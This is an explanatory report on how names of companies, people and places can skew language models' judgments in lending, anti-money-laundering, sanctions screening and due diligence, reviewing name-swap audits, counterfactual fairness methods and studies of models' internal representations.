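# How Company, Person and Place Names Distort Language Model Judgments in Finance and Compliance

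## What names do in documents that language models assess

Banks, insurers and investors use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to read documents about companies and people. These include loan files, fraud alerts, possible matches with sanctions lists and background reports on business partners. Nearly all of them contain names. A *name cue* is a company, person or place name that can affect a model's judgment apart from the evidence in the document. For example, a model might approve a loan file under one name and reject it under another, even though all the figures are the same.

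AI is common in finance and compliance, but much of it never processes a name. CCAF's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a Cambridge University survey of 352 firms, put the share piloting or using AI of any kind at 57% for fraud detection, 54% for credit risk and underwriting, and 52% for money-laundering and identity checks. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reported that 13 banks in workshops with European supervisors ran credit scoring and fraud detection mainly on decision trees, which sort cases through a chain of tests on data such as income or payment history. A tree that works on financial ratios and payment dates does not use the director's surname.

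Language models tend to handle the reading, checking and summarising around such scores. In *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, a speech for the European Central Bank, Machado (2026) listed legal and document analysis among the three main areas where banks now use generative AI. In this work, the model processes the whole text, including names.

### One loan file and four kinds of work

Calder Tile Imports Ltd is an invented company in Oldham, a town near Manchester. It has eleven employees, buys ceramic tiles from two factories in Spain and sells them to builders' merchants. Yusuf Karahan is its director and only owner. The company is applying for a £150,000 credit line because it pays the factories when the tiles leave Spain, but its customers pay sixty days after delivery. Last year it made a profit of £110,000 on sales of £2.4 million, and it has never missed a payment. The file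 holds three years of accounts, bank statements, supplier invoices and the application form, and nothing in it concerns crime, sanctions or politics.

In credit assessment, the bank works out whether Calder can repay, how much to lend and on what terms. For a company loan, an account manager usually writes up the customer, the accounts, the purpose of the loan, the collateral (assets the bank can claim if the borrower fails to pay), the risks and the manager's own comments. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria that checks these write-ups against the bank's lending policy. The model, Claude Opus 4.8, first turned the policy's 90 paragraphs into 36 rules. It then checked each application against the rules one by one and returned a verdict, such as "compliant" or "missing information", with a justification.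 On 11 real applications, it flagged 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that the bank already knew about and found others that staff had overlooked. It also raised false alarms, and Voboril recommends it only as an aid to human reviewers. The client data was not anonymised, so the model's input included the names.

Suppose Calder gets its credit line. Software then monitors the account for signs of fraud or money laundering, and three round-number payments to a new Spanish account in one week might trigger an *alert*, which flags a customer or transaction for review. An analyst checks the payments, the customer's profile, the bank's guidance and any earlier cases, then dismisses the alert, keeps the account under watch or escalates the case for investigation. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) gave a language model the same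 kinds of evidence and had it recommend one of the three outcomes, citing evidence for each main claim. Banks already use such tools. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, told Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, that AI agents halve the time its staff need to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts.

Sanctions screening starts with a name. Governments publish lists of people and companies with whom banks may not do business, and banks search these lists for every customer. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) describes how banks handle the resulting alerts, almost all of which are false. A level-1 analyst compares the customer's name and date of birth with the list entry, clears the alert if the two are plainly different people, and sends the rest to a level-2 investigator. Huyut gave language models the level-1 analyst's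 job. For Calder, a model might have to decide whether its director is the "Yousef Karakhan" on a sanctions list.

*Entity matching* means deciding whether two records refer to the same person or company. It can be hard even when the names are spelled identically. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) shows two entries from Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, both for a Khalid Mehmood. The men have different fathers and identity numbers, but a rule-based matching program gave the pair a score of 0.98, close to the maximum.

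Due diligence is the background check that a bank or investor makes before entering a business relationship, and it is more thorough for riskier customers. It includes a search for *adverse media*, news reports that link a person or company to crime or misconduct. In *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) built an agent that searches the web for a name and retrieves the top ten results. For each page, a language model scores from 0 to 1 how likely it is that the page concerns the right person, how negative the description is and how risky the activity is. It then gives an overall verdict. Thousands of people can share a common name, so a report on Mr Karahan could include news about someone else.

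### Three routes from a name to a verdict

A name can point to a known entity. Suppose Mr Karahan had called his firm Northern Rock Tiles Ltd. For a tile importer in the north of England that is a natural choice, but Northern Rock was also a British bank that suffered a run in 2007 and ended in state ownership. The training text of any large language model will contain a good deal about that episode. If the model recommends a smaller credit line for Northern Rock Tiles than for Calder on the same accounts, the bank's history is the likely reason. A well-regarded name can help in the same way. In an example from *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), a model's advice on a company fell from "buy" to "hold" when the analysis came from "a retail investor blog" instead of "JP Morgan's top analyst", although revenue, valuation and growth were the same. (That change altered the analyst's standing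 as well as the name, so it isn't a pure case.)

A name can also signal what group a person belongs to. "Yusuf Karahan" suggests a man of Turkish origin, probably from a Muslim family, though the name has no bearing on cash flow. First names hint at age too. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across more than 300,000 answers, the choices varied with the gender, age, popularity and race that the names suggested, and depended heavily on the sentence around the blank. Place names carry similar associations. "Oldham" and "Harrogate" suggest different incomes and neighbours.

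The third route is language and script. The same man may appear as Yusuf Karahan in one document and as Юсуф Карахан in another, and his firm could trade as Calder Seramik İthalat Ltd. Şti., Turkish for Calder Ceramic Import Ltd. Both are the same in every version, so a harsher verdict on one version would be a reaction to how foreign the writing looks. Spelling causes a separate difficulty in sanctions screening, because one name can have several correct forms. A Turkish bank may record the Arabic name Abd al-Rahman as Abdurrahman, to take one of Huyut's examples, and the search has to find the person under either spelling.

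The common element is *associative generalization*, in which a model applies what it has learned about a name, or about similar names, to the case at hand without evidence that it applies. Suppose the model's summary warns that Calder "may be exposed to political risk in Turkey", but the invoices show two factories, both in Spain. Nothing in the file except the director's name could have prompted the warning. If the invoices had shown a Turkish supplier, the same sentence would have been a fair reading of the evidence.

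The legal scholar Julian Nyarko explains how this happens in a Stanford HAI interview, *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024). A language model continues a text with whatever is most probable given its training text. If cars from sellers with Black-sounding names sold for less in the classified ads it was trained on, a lower figure becomes more likely after such a name, even if no one intended it. When Nyarko's team asked GPT-4 what to offer for a used bicycle, it suggested about $150 for a seller with a white-sounding name and $75 for one with a Black-sounding name. The prompt contained little other information. When the team supplied a reference price in such questions, the gap disappeared.

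Names may have weaker effects in a loan file than in a one-line question about a bicycle, because a loan file is full of figures. But adding descriptive detail to the prompt sometimes widened the gaps in Nyarko's study.

### The résumé experiment

Economists faced the same problem when studying how employers respond to names. Real applicants with different names also differ in schooling, experience and other ways, some of which the employer can see but the researcher can't, so a gap in outcomes is weak evidence that the name caused it. Economists avoid this problem with a *correspondence audit*, a field experiment in which researchers send out matched applications that differ only in a signal such as the name, and compare the responses.

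The best-known résumé experiment on names is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They used Massachusetts birth certificates from the 1970s to choose names that were far more common among one race than the other. They then asked people in Chicago, thirty for each name, to guess the race of someone with that name. Maurice and Jerome were distinctively African American in the birth records, but they dropped both names because many people did not associate them with African Americans.

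Each job ad typically received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and one résumé in each pair was randomly assigned an African American name. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African American names. This gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the increase in callbacks from eight extra years of work experience.

A second result gets less attention but matters just as much for loan files. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate for White names from 8.5% to almost 11%. For African American names it rose from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The name seems to have changed how much the rest of the résumé counted, rather than just taking a fixed amount off every application's chances. If a model does something similar with Calder's file, good accounts will help less under one name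 than under another, and a test that uses only middling files could miss the difference.

Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that a name only suggests race, that some employers may not have noticed it, and that they measured callbacks rather than hiring. Names can also suggest social class, though the researchers found little relation between callbacks and the typical education of mothers who chose each name. No employer saw the same résumé under both names, so the experiment measures a difference between averages and cannot show what a particular employer would have done with the other version.

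### When the reader is a model

A language model removes that last obstacle because it can judge the same document twice with no memory of the first time, and can do so thousands of times at little cost. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran the résumé audit this way on 14 models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the candidate's first and last name, and answered yes or no to a phone interview, with the randomness in its answers set to zero.

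GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave different answers within 1,396 pairs. It said yes only to the White name in 953 of them and only to the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 newer models, seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, two did so weakly, and four showed no reliable gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that the later stages of training, where developers correct a model's behaviour, explain the shift. The models' dates fit this explanation, but the audit did not test it. Correspondence experiments on 11 models by Prasanna Tambe and co-workers, summarised by Knowledge at Wharton, also found slightly higher ratings for women and minority candidates than for White men.

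These findings do not automatically carry over to lending. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test by Vohra and Ravikiran that covered hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 comparisons they specified in advance remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Whether the model had to rate applicants or rank them mattered about as much as the names did. A bank therefore has to test the model it uses, on its own kind of document and with its own question. It also has more at stake than a single employer in Boston had. One recruiter's bias affects a few vacancies, but a bias in a model that reads every file can recur across the whole loan book.

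The basic tool for this is the *name swap*, which compares a model's answers on two copies of a document that differ only in the name. A tester might replace "Yusuf Karahan" with "Simon Hartley" throughout Calder's file, leave every figure unchanged, and ask the model again. If the verdict changes, the reason is still unclear, because the names differ in apparent origin and religion, and probably in how often they occur in English text.

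A *matched control name* is a comparison name that shares chosen features with the tested name, such as origin, gender, length and script, but not the feature under test. For Karahan, one control is "Kemal Aydemir", which is also Turkish, male, twelve letters long and in Latin script. If Karahan and Aydemir get the same verdict and Hartley gets a better one, the model is probably reacting to the group. If Karahan alone does worse, the cause is more likely specific to that name, perhaps a namesake in the news.

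*Masking* means replacing names with neutral placeholders before the model reads the document, so that Calder becomes "Company A" and its director "Person 1". It has to cover the filename as well as the text, so a loan application saved as "Karahan_Calder.pdf" is not fully masked. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, found that three leading models scored the same document differently when only its filename changed. An Asian name brought no penalty, but a label that referred to a person scored higher than no label, and other effects varied in size and direction from document to document. Masking the customer's name would defeat the purpose of sanctions screening, because the bank has to compare that name with the list.

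## Deciding when a name may affect the answer

Swapping names can show that a name changed a model's verdict, but not that the change was a mistake. For example, a model that clears Simon Hartley and escalates Yusuf Karahan is correct if it does so because a Yusuf Karahan is on the sanctions list. Testers therefore need to decide when a name may affect the answer before they run any swaps, and that depends mostly on the question the model has to answer.

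### Identity and merit

An identity question is a matter of entity matching, such as whether a customer is the listed person. The name is evidence here. OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* (2025) explains that sanctions screeners may have only a name and perhaps a country of residence, yet must still investigate partial matches. A merit question is about how to judge someone whose identity the bank already knows, such as whether Calder can repay £150,000 or whether three payments to a new Spanish account look like money laundering. The name usually has no bearing on either.

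Even when the question is who someone is, the name alone is rarely enough to answer it. In September 2026, OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, revised its advice on possible matches. It recommends comparing the whole list entry with what the bank knows about the customer, including aliases, birth date, nationality, identity numbers and address. Suppose 1,000 people share a listed man's name and the customer is equally likely to be any of them. The name alone then gives a 0.1% chance that the customer is the listed man. If their birth dates are spread over 55 years, or about 20,000 days, on average only 0.05 of the other 999 people would share his birth date. If the customer's birth date matches too, the chance rises to about 95%. A match on a rarer name would be stronger evidence by itself, so a model may properly consider how common a name is.

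An alert is only a reason to look further. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, advises that an alert is not in itself an indication of sanctions risk. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Transunion LLC v. Ramirez*, the American credit bureau TransUnion compared only first and last names, and marked people's credit reports with a "potential match" if both were the same as those of someone on the sanctions list. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021) reported that a California car dealership refused Sergio Ramirez credit for this reason in 2011. At that point it was still unclear whether he was the person listed. The resulting class action covered 8,185 people.

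Identity checks can also burden some groups more than others, even if nobody reacts to how a name sounds. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned of this in *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), an opinion it withdrew in 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Troutman Pepper (2021), the CFPB reasoned that matching on names alone may misidentify Hispanic, Asian and Black Americans more often because census data show less variety in their surnames. The remedy is to compare other identifiers as well as names.

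Most tasks mix identity and merit, so the same name can have proper and improper uses within one file.

| Task | Question asked | Legitimate use of the name | Illegitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit assessment | Can this applicant repay, and on what terms? | Finding the applicant's accounts, company registration and credit record | Cutting the limit because the name sounds foreign or resembles a failed bank's |
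| Fraud and money-laundering alerts | Do these payments need investigation? | Linking accounts that belong to the same party | Treating the payee's surname as a sign of crime |
| Sanctions screening | Is this customer the listed person? | Comparing spellings and aliases alongside birth date and identity number | Counting a shared ethnic origin as a match |
| Adverse media search | Does this report concern the customer, and how serious is it? | Finding reports and ruling out namesakes | Rating the same conduct as worse under some names |
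| Investment analysis | What are this company's prospects? | Retrieving its filings and share price | Raising the rating because the company is famous |

### Paths from the name to the verdict

A name can reach the verdict along three causal paths:

- name → verdict
- name → search → verified facts about the entity → verdict
- name → presumed group → verdict

On the direct path, the name affects the model's answer with no checked fact in between. This includes answers based on an incomplete, unchecked story about a bank called Northern Rock. If the model searches for the name and finds a court judgment against Calder for unpaid invoices, it has used the name only to find a record. The judgment is a good reason for a smaller credit line if it concerns the same Calder. On the group path, the model infers from "Karahan" that the director is of Turkish origin, and from his origin that he is a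 greater risk.

If the model reads only the loan file, swapping the name leaves the evidence unchanged, so a change in the verdict must come from the direct path or the group path. If the model can also search the web, a new name returns different pages, so the swap measures legitimate and illegitimate effects together. The tester can avoid this by giving the model the same saved search results each time.

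### Separating the paths in a money-laundering model

Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, separated the direct effect of a country label from its indirect effect through behaviour. Their models were classifiers that flag suspicious payments, but the same reasoning applies to names in language models.

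An account's country may affect its risk score in two ways. People in different countries may use their accounts differently, and a bank may have good reason to react to unusual activity. The model may also react to the country label itself. Let F(c, b) be the share of transactions that the model flags when the label is country c and account activity is what it would be in country b. For Germany (G) compared with the United States (US):

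- direct effect = F(G, US) − F(US, US)
- indirect effect = F(G, G) − F(G, US)
- total effect = F(G, G) − F(US, US)

The direct effect is the change in the answer when the label switches from American to German and activity stays at its American level. The indirect effect is the change in the answer when the label stays German and activity switches from its American level to its German level. The total effect is the sum of the two.

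The data came from an IBM simulation of about five million transactions, roughly 0.1% of them labelled as laundering. The simulation included no countries, so Multerer and colleagues inferred them from bank names and currencies. They built a behaviour score from the number and value of each account's transactions, and trained a separate model to predict how that score would change with the country. They tested a decision-tree model and two graph neural networks, GIN and PNA, which also learn from the network of payments between accounts.

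For the decision trees, the median country's total effect was a 49% rise in flags relative to the American baseline. Almost all of it came from behaviour, with a median direct effect of −1%. GIN relied on the label much more, with direct effects ranging from −79% for Canada to +590% for Saudi Arabia. For Finland, a direct effect of +88% and an indirect effect of −82% nearly cancelled out, so the total of +6% looked harmless. The *flip rate*, here the share of transactions whose verdict changed when the sender's country became the United States, was between 0.14% and 0.21% for all three models, so it barely distinguished them.

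Multerer and colleagues see a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because GIN gained most from the country and behaviour data. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of laundering caught, rose from 0.20 to 0.42. But PNA scored 0.58 with a median direct effect of 9%, so the most accurate model did not need to rely heavily on the label. Its direct effect for Belgium was still 46%. The study tested three models on simulated data, so it can't show how common the trade-off is, and its country figures don't describe real countries.

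The mathematics also does not settle which path is fair. An international student may have a new account and receive money from abroad for innocent reasons. A model that reacts only to this behaviour will still flag many students, as Multerer and colleagues acknowledge. A related difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* attributes to Hu, is deciding what to hold constant. If a tester renames Mr Karahan "Simon Hartley", should his Turkish birthplace and his transfers to relatives in Izmir stay in the file? The tester can reasonably keep them to isolate the effect of the name, or change them to test how the model treats a whole background.

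A further problem is that a language model has no separate column for country or ethnicity. *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (2023) argues that, because the models are so complex, earlier methods, including masking and name substitution, gave imprecise estimates of the causal effect of names. A bank can still compare the model's verdicts on matched documents, but it should be cautious about explaining what happened inside the model.

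### When the name predicts something

In the simulated data, 0.45% of transactions from Saudi Arabia involved laundering, compared with about 0.1% for most countries. GIN's reaction to the label therefore had some basis, because the label helped to predict laundering. Names can also be predictive, since what a model has learned about a name is often true. A lender who ignores true, predictive information will make more bad loans, and other borrowers may pay for them.

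Company names can be informative. McDevitt (2014), in *"A" Business by Any Other Name*, found that plumbing firms whose names began with A or a number received on average five times more service complaints than other firms, and also charged higher prices. A customer who knew only the names of two plumbers would have had some reason to avoid one called AAA Plumbing.

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) distinguish between whether an answer is true of the named person and whether the text supports it. The difference is easy to miss because the two usually go together. But when a model takes a *memory shortcut*, answering from what it remembers about a name instead of from the document, its answer can be true without being supported. In their tests on short texts, 98.6% of one model's unsupported answers were true of a famous namesake.

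A true but unsupported answer causes trouble for a bank because it is hard to catch. It passes when a reviewer checks it against outside records. If the model's memory is out of date or concerns another company, nothing in the file reveals the mistake. The model also judges a tile importer it recognises on its reputation as well as its accounts, but judges an obscure competitor on its accounts alone. It may even count some information twice, because a scandal that drove customers away has already reduced the sales figures.

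The bank can still use the information by instructing the model to search for it, cite a dated source and confirm that the source concerns the right company. The information then enters the verdict as verified facts that someone can check.

The reply fails where the task calls for outside knowledge. An adverse media search is meant to find what the customer's own documents leave out. An investor who asks about a listed company's competitors wants more than its annual report contains. Even checking a sanctions match can require general knowledge. OFAC gives the example of a customer who shares a name with a well-known sanctioned leader, but whose passport doesn't fit published photographs and reports. Masking names in such tasks could remove information the model needs, and tests can measure the harm. The better standard is whether the outside information is accurate, relevant and about the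 right entity.

The boundary isn't sharp, because a model that places Oldham in England is also using outside knowledge, and nobody would expect a citation for that. Before the test, the bank has to write down which background facts the model may use without a source and which need one.

### A firm's record and a group's average

If a search confirms that a company defaulted on two loans last year, that is a fact about that particular company. McDevitt's complaint figure is an average over many plumbing firms, and some firms with A names presumably do excellent work. Once a customer has a plumber's own complaint record, the first letter of the firm's name should add little information. An average for plumbers is also almost no help in judging tile importers.

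Group averages raise a further problem when the subject is a person. In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen describe a college admissions officer who discards Muhammad's application because his name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate. They distinguish groups that can act, such as organisations, from social categories such as race, which cannot. If a company decides to stop paying its suppliers, a bank can hold that decision against it, but people of Turkish origin, as a group, made no decision about Calder's invoices.

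Philosophers disagree about what the admissions officer did wrong. On Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's account, treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information reasonably available, including statistics, so the officer fails because he didn't read the CV properly. On Benjamin Eidelson's account, the officer fails to respect Muhammad's autonomy because he treats group membership as decisive evidence of how Muhammad will behave, although that is up to Muhammad.

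The difference matters when a model reads Calder's whole file carefully, then cuts the credit line slightly because of the director's surname. Lippert-Rasmussen's test might allow the cut if the statistic behind it were relevant. Eidelson's test gives more reason to object, though a model that makes only a slight cut is not obviously treating the surname as decisive. Beeghly argues in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* that no version of the idea of treating people as individuals adequately explains what is wrong with stereotyping.

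Predictive accuracy also doesn't settle whether a name may affect the answer. The philosopher Vanessa Scholes describes statistical discrimination as the use of a group statistic as a proxy for information about an individual, and distinguishes it from discrimination based on personal taste or prejudice. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a restaurant owner who refuses to hire people of a certain race because racist customers would stay away. The refusal seems discriminatory even if the owner's prediction is correct.

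A workable rule for testing is that, on a merit question, the model should not apply a group average to a person because of their name. This is stricter than some of these theories require. Where the law and the bank's policy allow a characteristic to count, the model should read it from the field that records it. For example, a life insurer that prices by age has the customer's birth date, so the model doesn't need to guess age from a name like "Doris".

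### Calder's three names

Calder's file contains the names of a company, a person and a place. The bank may use "Calder Tile Imports Ltd" to find the firm's registration, accounts and payment record. If the firm were called Northern Rock Tiles, it would be an error to give it a smaller credit line because of the history of the bank Northern Rock, even if the model remembered that history accurately. "Calder Seramik İthalat" should bring up the same records and lead to the same verdict. But the bank could reasonably ask why a firm trades under two names. In an earlier draft of the plumbing study, McDevitt (2011) found that firms using several names received more complaints. The bank should ask the same question whether the second name is Turkish or English, and it would be a good answer that the second name is a translation for suppliers.

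The name "Yusuf Karahan" matters when the bank checks the director's identity. If his birth date and passport number match those of the listed "Yousef Karakhan", the bank must act on the sanctions, even if the accounts are healthy. If they show that he is a different man, the alert should have no effect on the loan. In either case, the warning about political risk in Turkey would be an error.

"Oldham" helps distinguish Calder from companies with similar names elsewhere. If Calder offered its warehouse as collateral, the location would also affect what the bank could sell it for. But the town's average income is no evidence that Calder will miss a payment. The country where a supplier operates can matter much more. A factory in Iran would raise a sanctions question even if neither the factory nor its owner appeared on any list.

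## How associations with a name enter the judgment

Suppose a model lowers the credit line of Northern Rock Tiles, a tile importer, because of the bank called Northern Rock. To do so, it has to recognise the name, retrieve what it learned about the bank, and let that information affect its answer. A model can complete the earlier steps without the later ones. For example, it may retrieve information about the run on the bank and still judge the importer on its accounts.

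### Recognising a name

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a language model's internal activity into simpler patterns, to look for signs that the model recognizes a name. Some patterns became active at the end of a familiar name and others at the end of an unfamiliar one. They distinguished the film *12 Angry Men* from the invented "20 Angry Men", and they also worked for songs, cities and sports players. Recognition also helps determine whether a model answers a question. Changing the strength of these patterns could make the model refuse questions about names it knew, or invent details about names it didn't know.

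In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a similar signal in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger and newer model. The best single pattern correctly ranked a known name against an unknown one about 81% of the time.

Models can also recognize names mistakenly. When Wang and Song showed models names without any context, Gemini 3.8 Flash recognized 20% of the made-up control names as those of specific people, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 15%. A model could make the same mistake with a small firm that has an ordinary name.

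### When the document leaves a gap

Whether a model uses what it knows depends heavily on what the document contains. Wang and Song tested this in October 2026 with 995 people whose English Wikipedia pages were among the most viewed of the previous year. Most came from film and television, sport, music or politics. Each had up to four matched control names. For the singer Sheryl Crow, they might be:

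- Sheryl Hayes, with the same first name
- Dana Crow, with the same surname
- Sheryl Crowe, a near miss that differs by one letter
- Linda Barrett, a synthetic name that suggests the same region and gender

The same short text appeared under the famous name and its control names. If only "Sheryl Crow" changed the model's answer, the model was reacting to the singer rather than to the sound or origin of her name.

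Some texts contradicted the famous person's life, such as one describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others were *silent documents*, which contain no evidence on the question the model is asked. One reported only that the person had joined a community choir and practised every evening. The models had to label each person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender from the text alone, and to answer "cannot determine" if the text gave no basis for a label.

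Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna recognised between 93% and 99% of the famous names, but under the standard instructions none of them ever gave an answer from training when the text contradicted it. The models differed when the text omitted the person's occupation, age or country. Claude and Gemini always answered "cannot determine" for all three, while Luna supplied the occupation from training 17.0 percentage points more often for famous names than for synthetic ones. For example, when told only that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden, Luna gave her occupation as entertainment.

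Sharing a first name or surname with a celebrity had no such effect, and near misses triggered it in only about 1% of cases. Steady fame mattered more than a burst of attention. The gap in remembered occupations was 30.7 points for people who attracted readers throughout the year and 7.3 points for those with a single month's spike. The study did not test company names, but if they work similarly, a firm with decades of press coverage would be at greater risk than one briefly in the headlines.

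Gender was different, because an ordinary first name is enough to suggest it. Across famous and control names, Luna assigned a gender in 32% of silent documents, Claude in 14% and Gemini in 7%. These answers show that a model can avoid using its memory of a person and still draw on its associations with a group. They are not all clear errors, since "Sheryl" arguably does imply a gender.

Wang and Song then added one of three sentences to the instructions. In the threat version, they told the model that experts would check its labels and that inaccurate annotators would lose their place on the project. In the reward version, they promised a bonus for every specific label given instead of "cannot determine". In the third version, they told the model to work fast. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, Luna gave remembered answers for famous names than for synthetic names.

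| Instruction | Occupation | Age bracket | Country |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Work fast | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Threat | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| Reward | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |

Claude and Gemini barely moved, staying within 0.1 points of zero. Demanding accuracy made the problem worse for Luna, perhaps because the answers it remembered were nearly always true of the celebrity. A bank that instructs a model to complete every field in a due diligence form may create the same pressure.

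### From facts to ratings

When a document doesn't state a fact, it is fairly easy to spot that a model has supplied it from memory. A rating is harder to check because the document doesn't determine the correct number. Wang and Song also had the models rate applicants' suitability for leadership from 1 to 10, using only a short profile. When the profile listed only hobbies, a famous name raised the average rating by 0.28 points in Gemini and 0.22 in Luna. Claude gave almost everyone a 5. Wang and Song had set aside 695 of the 995 figures to check their first results. Gemini's increase held up in that group, but Luna's was smaller and not statistically reliable.

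Gemini's increase is small, but applicants with neutral names averaged only 1.08. Gemini had never supplied an occupation, age or country from memory, so a bank that tested it only on factual questions would have concluded that famous names had no effect.

A name can affect the judgment even when it isn't the applicant's. Adding that the applicant had once briefly met a celebrity at an airport raised Luna's leadership rating by 0.19 points on sparse profiles. On detailed profiles, the same sentence lowered the rating by 0.25 points, although Wang and Song did not confirm this drop on the figures they had set aside. The sentence also raised Luna's estimate of the applicant's income. Adding detail to a document may therefore not stop a name from distorting the judgment. In Calder's file, the equivalent might be a line in the account manager's notes saying that Mr Karahan once met a well-known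 politician at a trade fair.

The profiles were only a few sentences long, while real loan files are longer and contain some relevant evidence. Calder's accounts show what it earned last year, but they give only partial evidence of whether its management is capable. Partial evidence may be riskier than none. *CLADE* (2026) gave three small models pages that named only the broad family to which the right answer belonged. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer on 84% of pages with no relevant evidence but on only 55% of these partial ones, and the other two models showed similar drops. Only about half of the answers the models gave from partial pages were correct. The experiment didn't test whether names influenced the guesses, but it shows that models are likely to start guessing when the evidence is partial.

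In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), leading models declined to answer only 19% to 41% of questions that lacked essential information. Models sometimes recognised that something was missing but still gave a definite answer.

Researchers can also look for the influence of names where no evidence is missing. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests names in sentences that contain enough evidence to settle the answer.

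### Inside models that assess loans

If changing a name leaves a model's verdict unchanged, the name may have had no effect inside the model, or it may have had an effect that didn't carry through to the verdict. Two studies of mortgage decisions examined the internal numbers of open models, which anyone can inspect.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested five models from 2024 on 197 simulated applicants, changing only the applicants' race. They stated race outright or implied it through a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where fewer than 1% of students are Black. They didn't use personal names, so the study is only indirect evidence about the effect of names.

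More information about an applicant usually reduced the influence of race on the interest rates that models set. Given only a credit score and a stated race, Llama 3.1 8B set rates 59 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher on average for Black applicants. The gap fell to 5 basis points when the application also included income, debts, age and loan details. Command R went from charging Black applicants 97 basis points less to charging them 23 more. But for Llama 3.1 70B, the gap grew from 13 to 32 basis points with the fuller application. On a loan of Calder's size, 32 basis points would cost about £480 a year.

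To see where race entered the process, Cook and Kazinnik wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "Black" or "white". They compared the model's internal activity for each pair and condensed the differences into a direction, a pattern of changes that represents race at each layer. They could then measure how strongly any new text matched that pattern. In Mistral v0.3, the match was strongest at the university's name, so the model was treating "Howard" as a cue to race even though the application never mentioned it. A surname could plausibly work the same way.

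They also changed the activity along this direction while the model was working. This cut the average gap in interest rates by about a third. In Mistral, the gap fell from 14 basis points to 3.9 on full applications that stated race. This is better evidence of cause than the match alone, because changing the activity changed the rates. However, they chose the correction strength that worked best on the same applications, so it might work less well on new ones. In one test, the average gap shrank but the number of applicants with different rates rose.

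*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, loan and county, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. Google's Gemma 3 12B approved 27.13% of the Black-named applications and 27.27% of the White-named ones. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10, so an ordinary name-swap test would have found almost no effect.

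Inside the model, the two sets of applications did differ. Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the internal numbers for each Black-named application from those for its White-named twin, then averaged the results. The size of this average difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 near the end, then dropped to about 8 in the final layer. At its peak, it was only about 1% of the model's overall activity. Gemma's internal numbers therefore contained information that separates the names, though this measurement alone doesn't show that the information affected its judgments.

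They tested that with *steering*, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activity and observes how the answer changes:

new activity = original activity + strength × average difference

Adding the pattern at a strength of 40 in some middle layers turned nearly all of 32 approvals of White-named applicants into rejections, so the pattern can affect the verdict. But that strength means adding forty times the average difference between the paired files. Without this addition, Gemma treated the two groups almost identically, so the result is closer to a stress test than to a picture of normal lending.

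For comparison, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the test with pairs of names from the same racial group, and steering had much less effect. This supports the view that the effect depends on race and not just on any change of name. But the same-race differences were also much smaller to begin with, so multiplying them by the same strength produced weaker steering.

The direction of the effect is harder to interpret. In Gemma, steering rejected applications towards the other race's pattern seldom led to approval, whether the applicant had a Black or a White name. The failures with Black-named applications may therefore reflect rejections that were harder to reverse in general, rather than a one-way prejudice. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering worked best on Black-named applications, and in Llama 3.1 8B it mostly produced incoherent output.

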